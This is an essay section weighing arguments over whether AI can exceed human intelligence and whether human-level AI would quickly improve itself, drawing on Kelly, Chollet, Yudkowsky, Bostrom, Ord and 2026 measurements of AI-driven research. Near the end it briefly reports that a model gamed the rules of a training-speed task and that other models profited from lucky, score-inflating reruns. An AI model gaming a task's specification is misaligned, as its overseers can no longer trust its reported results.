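People who expect superintelligence often argue that any general-purpose computer can, in principle, carry out any computation that another can, so silicon can do whatever a brain does. Kelly answered that this is true only with unlimited memory and time, and that in practice two very different machines won't do the same things equally fast. He concluded that only something like living tissue could think much as people do at a useful speed. He added that the closer engineers came to real brain tissue, the more sensible it would be to make a human instead.

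His premise is sound, but silicon might still be hopelessly slow at some things neurons do well and enormously faster at others. The blog post accepts that simulating a brain, with all its noise and redundancy, would be inefficient, and that brains were still better than supercomputers at many fairly basic tasks, mostly because so many of their parts work at once. But it denies that anyone needs to copy a brain.

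Kelly compared artificial minds to flying machines. People took their inspiration for flight from flapping wings, then built machines with propellers and fixed wings, which no animal has. He meant that artificial minds would be alien to us, not above us. But aeroplanes are both alien to birds and much faster. Similarly, later in 2017, a new version of AlphaGo taught itself Go in three days without studying any human games, and played far better than any person.

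### Whether people are near the limit

Kelly pointed out that temperature and speed have limits, and thought that reason probably does too. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he asked. Perhaps we are, but the fact that a limit exists is not evidence that we are near it. The speed of light, for example, is about thirty million times the speed of a sprinter.

There are some reasons to think the human level is not the limit. The blog post lists features of the body that may have stopped people from becoming cleverer. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Smaller and more tightly packed neurons seem to help with complex thinking, but ours are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Evolution also selected people for getting on with one another, which isn't always the same as reasoning well. An AI running in a data centre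 has other constraints, such as the cost of electricity, but not these. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which draws on research into human expertise, finds that prediction has real limits, but that these hardly set a meaningful upper bound on what AI could do.

Kelly's evidence on growth was better. He asked many AI experts whether machine intelligence was improving exponentially, and they all said that they had no way to measure it and that it wasn't working that way. Even Ray Kurzweil wrote back that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computing power and complexity, so ability rises one level at a time while the effort grows exponentially. This is a reason to doubt some forecasts of speed, but it doesn't show how many levels there are above the human one.

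### The no free lunch theorem

Kelly also claimed that human minds are not general. He argued that evolution shaped human intelligence for survival on one planet, so it occupies only a corner of the space of possible minds. He thought every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would, as a Swiss army knife does.

In November 2017 François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a similar claim. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* is mostly about bottlenecks that would slow a self-improving machine, but it also states that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and cites the no free lunch theorem as proof.

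David Wolpert published the first theorems of this kind in the 1990s. They show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). Suppose someone has to predict the third of three coin flips, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After two heads, the third flip can be heads or tails, so either prediction is right in one of the two remaining sequences. The same is true after any other first two flips, so every method, however clever, is right in exactly four of the eight sequences.

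The theorem also applies to searching for the best option. One example is looking for the highest point on a map by measuring the height at one place after another. Walking uphill usually works because neighboring places tend to have similar heights. If the heights were randomly shuffled among the places, the height of one place would nearly always be no guide to the height of the next, and walking uphill would be no better than picking places at random.

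Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of problems if and only if the set includes every shuffled version of every problem in it and all the problems are equally likely. They add that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For example, a hiker never has to cross a version of Switzerland whose elevations have been shuffled.

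Chollet's essay annoyed Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. In his December 2017 blog post *Quickies*, he called the theorem trivial and thought that using it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay.

### Yudkowsky's coins

Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the mathematics more carefully in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where he asked how well different rules would predict a coin that may or may not be fair.

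One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It suits a coin that comes up heads 73% of the time, and it never changes. Another always gives 0.5. The third is Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every possible bias, from never heads to always heads, as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives this probability of heads on the next flip:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The probability of heads is 1/2 before any flips. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, so tails still has a probability of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the probability of heads is 151/227, or about two-thirds.

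Yudkowsky compared the rules in words, but they are also easy to compare with numbers. A standard measure of error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and lower values are better. The table gives the expected average over the first 200 flips.

| The coin | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 73% of the time | 0.197 | 0.201 | 0.250 |
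| Heads 7% of the time | 0.501 | 0.069 | 0.250 |
| Fair | 0.303 | 0.255 | 0.250 |

With a fair coin, every sequence of flips is equally likely, so the bottom row meets the assumption of the no free lunch theorem. Nothing can beat always predicting 0.5 there. Laplace's rule does worse by only 0.005, and on the two biased coins it does better by about 0.05 and 0.18. Yudkowsky concluded that the rule may not be a free lunch, but that its disadvantage is small.

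Wolpert's theorem is true, but it would limit an intelligent machine only in a world without patterns. Someone who believed that every sequence was equally likely would see a thousand heads in a row and still give tails a 50% chance on the next flip. People don't reason that way, and anyone who did couldn't predict everyday things such as the sunrise or the price of bread. Wolpert used the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a tool for proofs, and has written that his theorems shouldn't be read as advocating it.

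In a world with patterns, some prediction rules are more general than others. Laplace's rule adapts to a coin of any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 0.73. But if the flips keep repeating heads-tails-tails, Laplace's rule will settle on a one-third chance of heads and miss the repetition, which a person would soon notice. Yudkowsky therefore ranked people above Laplace's rule. He ranked Solomonoff induction above people. It is an ideal method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with short programs. No real computer can run it, so it serves only to mark the top of the ranking.

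Chollet had written that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. Yudkowsky replied that people have walked on the Moon, which an octopus couldn't do. Evolution never prepared humans for the Moon, but the Moon is enough like the Earth that learning from experience still works there.

### What is left of Chollet's point

Much of what Chollet said withstands criticism, but his conclusion does not. People would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, so nobody's intelligence is general without qualification. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) criticises the assumption that all situations are equally likely, but accepts the weaker result that no universal method can learn from data alone. Any learner has to start with some assumptions about its world. Laplace's rule, for example, assumes that a coin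 has a fixed bias.

The top row of the table also supports what Kelly said about specialists. The fixed guess of 0.73 beats Laplace's rule on the coin it was made for, but only by 0.004. A specialist's advantage may be larger in jobs other than coin-flipping, depending on the job, and the theorem can't be used to predict its size.

A single machine may still be able to handle many kinds of problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are mostly simple, in the sense that a short program could produce them, and that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns too. Networks designed for images could compress data from fields unrelated to images, and language models tended to generate simple sequences even before training.

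The argument came back in December 2025, when Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS", because people are highly specialised and can't see it. He said that "we suck" at chess, for example, because we don't have the memory to search through many lines of play. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but thought that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

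LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that people, with limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. They also apply the no free lunch argument to energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets nothing. This is correct, but Bostrom never required infinitely many tasks, only the ones that interest people.

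Hassabis and LeCun seem to differ less about brains than about how to use the word "general". LeCun's view is also awkward for Kelly. Both think human minds are specialised, but LeCun's main evidence is that people are bad at chess and that even the world's best player, Magnus Carlsen, only looks good compared with other people. If that is right, people are nowhere near the maximum, at least in chess. The paper also recommends aiming for AI that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do". Anyone worried about superintelligence would worry about such an AI too, whether or not it was general.

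### How uneven progress has been

Bart Selman told the Asilomar panel to expect machines to surpass people in some areas but not in others, and he predicted that this unevenness would last. Part of this had already happened. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bart Selman*, he had pointed out that for certain kinds of mathematics a machine could take billions of reasoning steps in a fraction of a second, which no person could come close to doing.

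Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", one that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. Even a single skill can be uneven. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of a hypothetical system that is better than any person at getting people to donate $5 but worse than people at getting them to join a monastery. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a silly mistake doesn't prove a system is stupid, and that a brilliant result on one test doesn't prove it is clever at anything else.

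Recent test results mostly fit this. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the new model's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the same model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

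| Test | What counts as success | Best AI score when the test came out | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solving environments that people can solve | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Correct answers | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a professional's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

The model's exam score was a poor guide to the share of professional work it could do. The percentages also aren't on a common scale. People could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, so 79% is still below the human mark. On the exam, 74.2% is probably more than any one person could score, because nobody is an expert in that many fields. The freelance projects come from many trades, and a single freelancer who tried all of them would probably fail most. Whether the model is above or below human level on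 those projects depends on whether it is compared with one person or with a different professional for each job.

Even on a single test, which of two models does better can also depend on the software around them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, below Fable 5.2, but 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

All three scores also rose quickly. Kelly wrote in 2017 that machines would beat people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That is still true at the end of 2026, but the areas where people are ahead are shrinking quickly. The same few models are making the gains across fields, whereas Kelly expected a separate specialist in each. This is much closer to what Felten described, with machines overtaking people in one dimension after another.

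### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is now the best place to look for an answer to Kelly's question about the maximum. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a conjecture that tightly bounds how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

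Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The problem was one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a group of experienced forecasters had put the chance of AI solving another of them by the end of the year at 10%.

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not a clean test of machine against human. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting from a simpler setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Within hours of his announcement, another mathematician made public a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it is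 correct, the problem was within human reach, and the proof with Claude is not evidence of a human limit.

The pace of AI mathematics is better evidence. Williams recounts that in the six months up to that day, AI systems settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, and OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. No mathematician has ever matched that in half a year. People may still be able to prove anything that a machine can, given enough time, but they clearly don't produce new mathematics at the maximum possible speed or volume.

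The proof is also a good example of strange intelligence. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Masullo's draft is less than a two-hundredth of that length. A mathematician who finds a proof can usually explain it too, but here the ability to find the proof came without the ability to explain it. This doesn't always happen. A month earlier, AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts did manage to unpack that proof, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

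Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams is less sure, because he thinks the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics, he thinks, while struggling to plan a wedding. One difference is that a computer can check a proof easily and with certainty, whereas somebody has to judge whether a wedding went well. AI research involves both kinds of task. A program can immediately measure whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a new training method works may take weeks and a great deal of computing power.

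## Whether human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence

An AI that thinks of a new training method in a second still has to wait for the result if testing the method takes weeks. Much of the argument over the intelligence explosion is about how much such delays would slow an AI that was helping to build its successor. People in the debate disagreed about whether the AI's improvements would merely add up or each would speed up the next, though few doubted that a human-level AI could do some AI research.

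### Good and Chalmers

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described the idea in 1965. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage. Good imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so it could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

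- Somebody builds a machine that is better than any person at every kind of intellectual work.
- Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine is a better designer than any person.
- It therefore designs a machine that is better than itself.
- The new machine does the same, and so do its successors, for many rounds.
- The rounds are short enough, and the gains large enough, to leave people far behind.

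A designer better than the people who built the first machine should be able to improve on their work, which supports the step to "better than itself." But that work took thousands of researchers and chip engineers decades, and a machine that is better than any one of them may not be better than all of them together. Running many copies of it would help. Even then, the passage gives no numbers for "many rounds" or "short enough."

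David Chalmers, who later sat on the Asilomar panel, tried to specify how large the gains would be. His 2010 version of the argument relies on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, it will design a machine about 10% more intelligent than itself. At exactly 10% a round, intelligence doubles in a little over seven rounds and grows a thousandfold in 73. Those 73 rounds would take 73 years if each lasted a year, or about 17 months if each lasted a week. The thesis alone does not imply a sudden rise, because it does not specify how long a round takes.

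Chalmers's evidence was that a fairly small difference in ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, had determined whether someone designed a computer or produced nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this one example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate over many rounds. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right to me, but they show only that the thesis is unsupported, not that it is false.

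### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom split the problem in two. He called the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality, optimisation power. He called the difficulty of improving the system any further recalcitrance. Then:

Rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

At first, people supply all the optimisation power, meaning the effort that goes into improving the system. Once the system does much of this work itself, each improvement also increases optimisation power, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, rises enough to cancel the effect. Most of the sceptics' arguments against an intelligence explosion are in effect reasons to expect recalcitrance to rise.

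Bostrom gave several reasons why human-level AI might remain easy to improve. If the first such AI were a computer copy of a human brain, for example, its makers could probably speed it up by leaving out unnecessary biological detail. A system that had learned from a small database could learn from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds both cases plausible but thinks Bostrom gave them too much weight, because easy improvements run out. Bostrom conceded that improvements to brain copies might soon bring diminishing returns.

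In one of Bostrom's worked examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The example assumes that the system and its human makers contribute equally to improving it at the start, and that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, halves whenever intelligence doubles. After 17 months, intelligence is only about 25 times its starting level, so nearly all the growth comes in the last month. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinity. He treats the infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must become dominant before then.

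### How fast is fast

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. By these definitions, Musk's answer of "days" at Asilomar meant a fast takeoff, while other panellists' answer of "years" meant a moderate one.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of takeoff speed based on economic growth, which avoids having to decide when a takeoff begins and ends. As AI Impacts quotes it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, world output takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, faster than China at the height of its boom, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the biggest economic change in history. Christiano expected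 a slow takeoff because he thought AI that could greatly raise growth would arrive some years before AI that could double the economy in a year.

AI Impacts checked this against history, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC. This favours Christiano, though figures for the ancient economy are very rough, and no earlier technology could do its own research. Yudkowsky rejects the test because he thinks growth may stay at about 5% a year until a machine can kill everyone, in which case a takeoff would never appear in economic statistics.

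### A simple growth model

Suppose that intelligence is a number, I, which equals 1 at the human level, and that its rate of growth depends on its own size:

dI/dt = I^p

The exponent p describes how much a smarter machine speeds up the next improvement. If machines do all the research, Bostrom's optimisation power is proportional to I, and p determines how recalcitrance changes as I increases.

| | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
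|---|---|---|---|
| Recalcitrance when I doubles | Doubles | Stays the same | Halves |
| Time for the first doubling | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Time for the second | 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Time for the third | 4 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| Total time to reach I = 1000 | 999 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore take longer and longer if p is below 1, but if p is above 1 they shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. With p = 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on never adds up to more than 1. When p = 1, growth is exponential, which need not be fast. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold.

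Much of the dispute about an explosion is therefore a dispute about p. Economists have a way of breaking it into parts, which Ord explains. New ideas come from researchers, and AI can be the researchers. Let A be how efficiently AI uses computing power, and suppose that a company has a fixed amount of computing power. Doubling A then lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so the rate of discovery rises only in proportion to their number raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones go, and a number β measures how quickly. The combined exponent is:

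p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7, so that twice as many researchers get about 62% more done. If β is 0.5, p is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 1, p is 0.7, and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. Fairly small differences in how fast ideas run out can therefore decide whether there is an explosion. Ord points out that this is a model of efficiency, not intelligence, and may understate what could happen, since AI could also do research on making itself smarter.

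The value of p may also change over time. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which world population was growing so much faster than exponentially that it would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted the data well for much of the twentieth century, but then growth slowed. Measuring p above 1 for AI research over a few years would provide the same kind of evidence that the population forecasters had.

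### Why the length of a round matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies release one model and then build another. Ord calls the length of each cycle the "generation time" and thinks most models of the intelligence explosion have neglected it.

If improvement in the p = 2 case instead happens in separate rounds, each adding I² to I, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1806. The smooth version has already reached infinity when the version in rounds has only reached 2. If every round takes the same time, no formula for the gains can produce infinity by a given date, because only finitely many rounds fit before it. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the condition on time, but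 rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly to meet it.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of how AI progress could accelerate. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI takes over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years and makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series finishes within four years. But factories need time to build each new generation of chips. Ord expects the time between generations to reach a minimum, after which growth may continue to be faster than exponential without heading for infinity.

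Even at six months each, four rounds would take the system in the example above from 1 to 1806 in two years. Different kinds of improvement also have very different generation times. Changing the software around a model is quick, training a new model takes much longer, and inventing a better way to make chips may take years.

### The trouble with measuring it

In a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten used chess to argue that an intelligence explosion was far from certain. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. For more than thirty years, the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly, even though computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. Felten thought designing machines might well follow the same pattern. If the rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence,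 intelligence grows like T log T over time T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

Thorstad makes the same argument using Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains. He also notes that the best circuits had 3500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds hard to believe. He invites his opponents to name a measure that has risen exponentially.

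Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on how it is measured, and Ord more or less provides an example in chess ratings. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity that determines the odds of one player beating another. A gain of 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, and a gain of 400 multiplies them by ten. The linear rise in chess programs' ratings is therefore an exponential rise in their odds of winning, and it is unclear which description is better.

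This weakens the argument from chess, but it also makes p hard to measure, because p can be 0 on one scale and 1 on another. People can avoid this problem by recording how many months pass between one clearly defined ability and the next, and whether the gaps are shrinking.

### Chollet's bottlenecks

François Chollet's essay of November 2017 argued for something close to p = 0. He thought that self-improvement is common and does not lead to explosions. For example, better robots can make better robots, a larger empire has a larger army, and an investor with more money can make more. In a passage quoted by MIRI, which published Yudkowsky's reply, Chollet explained that these things don't grow without limit because other parts of the system "inevitably start acting as bottlenecks" and opposing forces appear.

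Science was Chollet's main example, because it solves problems and makes its own tools. Physicists helped to create computers, which then helped physicists. But he judged that physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics was not moving significantly faster than in 1920. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that sustaining this linear progress takes exponentially more people and equipment. He cited work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries and found that the ratings stayed flat over time in every field. The numbers of papers and patents have grown exponentially, but Chollet thought these measured how many people work in science, not what they discover.

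He said this happens because new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, larger fields spend more effort on communication, and the cheap experiments have already been done. He expected a self-improving AI to face the same friction, though he told his interviewer that this was an intuition, not a proof.

If steady progress needs exponentially growing effort, then an AI whose research capacity grew only steadily would slow down, doing worse than science has. But each step forward might multiply the research capacity instead of adding to it, as when a new model does the work of twice as many researchers. Then the outcome depends on whether capacity grows faster than difficulty, which is the comparison of λ with β again. The history of science gives some idea of how quickly ideas get harder to find, but little idea of what happens when the researchers themselves improve, because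 human brains were much the same in 2000 as in 1900.

Chollet also said in the interview that society adjusts its spending on science to keep progress linear, because people expect linear progress. If so, the flat curves partly reflect spending choices, which makes them weaker evidence of a natural limit.

His other argument was that no individual has ever built an AI. Civilisation does it over a long time, with books, computers and the internet, and a single AI could no more do it alone than a single person could. This is the gap in Good's argument, since a machine could be better than any one designer without being better than all of them together. However, a company with a human-level AI could run a great many copies of it and give them books, computers and the internet.

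### Thinking and experimenting

Kevin Kelly made a related point in his April 2017 essay for The Technium. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that nobody can learn how cells age just by reading every paper and thinking about it. Biologists have to do experiments, which can go no faster than the cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help to choose promising experiments, but they are fast only because they leave things out, and researchers have to check them against reality. Kelly thought that inventing better minds would also take data, trial and error, so a machine could not think its way to a smarter machine overnight.

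Kelly's examples suit medicine and physics better than AI. Biologists have to wait for cells to divide, whereas AI researchers do most of their experiments on computers, which can run many at once and keep getting faster. AI research is therefore limited mostly by the supply of computing power, which takes time to expand because it requires new factories, power stations and other infrastructure. Kelly's argument is good against Musk's timescale of "days", which would leave almost no time to train a new model. It is much weaker against a takeoff of a few years, and Kelly himself expected AI to speed up discovery significantly.

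Thorstad cites two industries in which research became less productive. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by spending vastly more on research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. He thinks AI systems doing research would meet the same problem, because new ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

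He also explains how bottlenecks limit the gains from automation. If nine of a process's ten equal parts become instantaneous, the whole process goes only ten times as fast. So if experiments take up a tenth of an AI company's time and nothing can shorten them, perfectly automating everything else brings at most a tenfold speed-up. That would still fit ten years of progress into one, so a bottleneck of this kind rules out infinite growth but not most of what worried Bostrom.

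### Yudkowsky's and Barak's replies

Yudkowsky began his reply by saying that he was only testing whether Chollet's arguments were valid, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Some of his points go beyond testing Chollet's arguments.

Chollet had claimed that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially. Yudkowsky answered that world output has done so for a long time, because people found ways around each shortage. This counterexample refutes Chollet's general claim, but not his narrower claim about science. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear. He attributed this to bureaucracy and to human brains, which can't hold everything and must each start learning from scratch. He may be right, but he offered this explanation as an opinion. World output also takes too long to double to be an example of an explosion.

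Yudkowsky answers the claim that one machine can't outdo what a civilisation has built up with AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned Go without human games. People had developed the theory of Go over centuries, with books, schools and thousands of strong players, and the program surpassed them in three days. The example refutes the claim as a general rule. But Go is very different from Kelly's example of cells, because a program can play a game in moments and learn for certain who won. AlphaGo Zero also didn't design its successor. Yudkowsky himself said that nothing like recursive self-improvement was involved, and used the case to show how fast ability can rise without it.

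Chollet had also argued that if intelligence conferred great power, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would show that no human can walk on the Moon, because the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. All humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. This is a good reply to the argument about IQ, but it is about how large a gap in ability can be, not how quickly one can develop. Chollet could cite human history for his side, because humans existed for about 200,000 years before any of them reached the Moon, and they got there mostly by using knowledge that earlier generations had gathered.

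Chollet claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which AI researchers run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same. He guessed that progress might go fifty times faster, whereas making the computers a thousand times faster and leaving the researchers unchanged would speed it up by a factor of five at most. It is hard to believe that faster researchers would make no difference, so the reply succeeds against Chollet's wording. But whether human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence depends on the size of the speedup, and the figure of fifty is a guess.

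Most of the other replies show only that Chollet had not proved his case. For instance, Chollet wrote that a mind needs a body, an upbringing and an environment to learn from. Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience. He pointed out that this doesn't mean it needs a lot, but he had no evidence that a little is enough.

Boaz Barak liked more of Chollet's essay than he had expected, but disagreed with it about scientific progress. He thought that progress had been accelerating because scientists use their discoveries to make more, as when computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He added that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. If he is right about acceleration, Chollet's main example fails. But Barak's examples show only that this feedback exists, which Chollet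 accepted. They disagreed about whether it is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making discoveries, and examples of better tools can't settle that.

### AI in AI research by late 2026

None of them could observe AI systems doing AI research, because there was very little of it in 2017. Now there is a good deal. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, AI agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research software and run experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

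Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether two models could carry out an entire AI research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human researchers' gain, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs and benefited from lucky results, though their own notes indicate that this would inflate their scores.

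Owen and Bye then tried newer models that already knew the paper. Those models came closer but still fell short, so models had trouble carrying out the right idea as well as finding it. One successful paper is a small sample, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. Still, the kind of human-level AI researcher that Good's argument needs should have succeeded at least when it already knew the paper.

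Models do better when a computer can score the result. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that a Fable model set a new speed record for training a small image-recognition program. It used new ideas of its own, whereas earlier models had mostly just trimmed the training schedule, but it also gamed the rules of the task. Yet *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear acceleration by August in the public records for seven similar problems, including image recognition, file compression and the chess program Stockfish. Over the same period, discoveries in mathematics and of software security flaws had sped up noticeably. This difference is a little puzzling, since a computer can check the answers in all of these fields.

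The companies' private results look different. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power does not explain this. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

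The estimate is shaky. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. But even the low figures are hard to reconcile with the view that bottlenecks hold self-improvement to a constant pace, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

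Bottlenecks appear to be moving, much as Chollet and Kelly would have predicted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI, after examining its own research, expects tasks that resist automation to take up a growing share of researchers' work. The company also expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, which OpenAI linked to both wider use of its coding agent and more available computing power.

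Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, finds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This is Solomonoff's series with new numbers, and it depends on p staying high while ability rises a long way. METR's figure covers one increase in pace, over about a year, at one company. That increase could be the start of an explosion or a single gain from automating the easiest parts of research. The next few generations of models should help distinguish the two, because in an explosion the pace would have to rise again after coding and routine experiments had already been automated.

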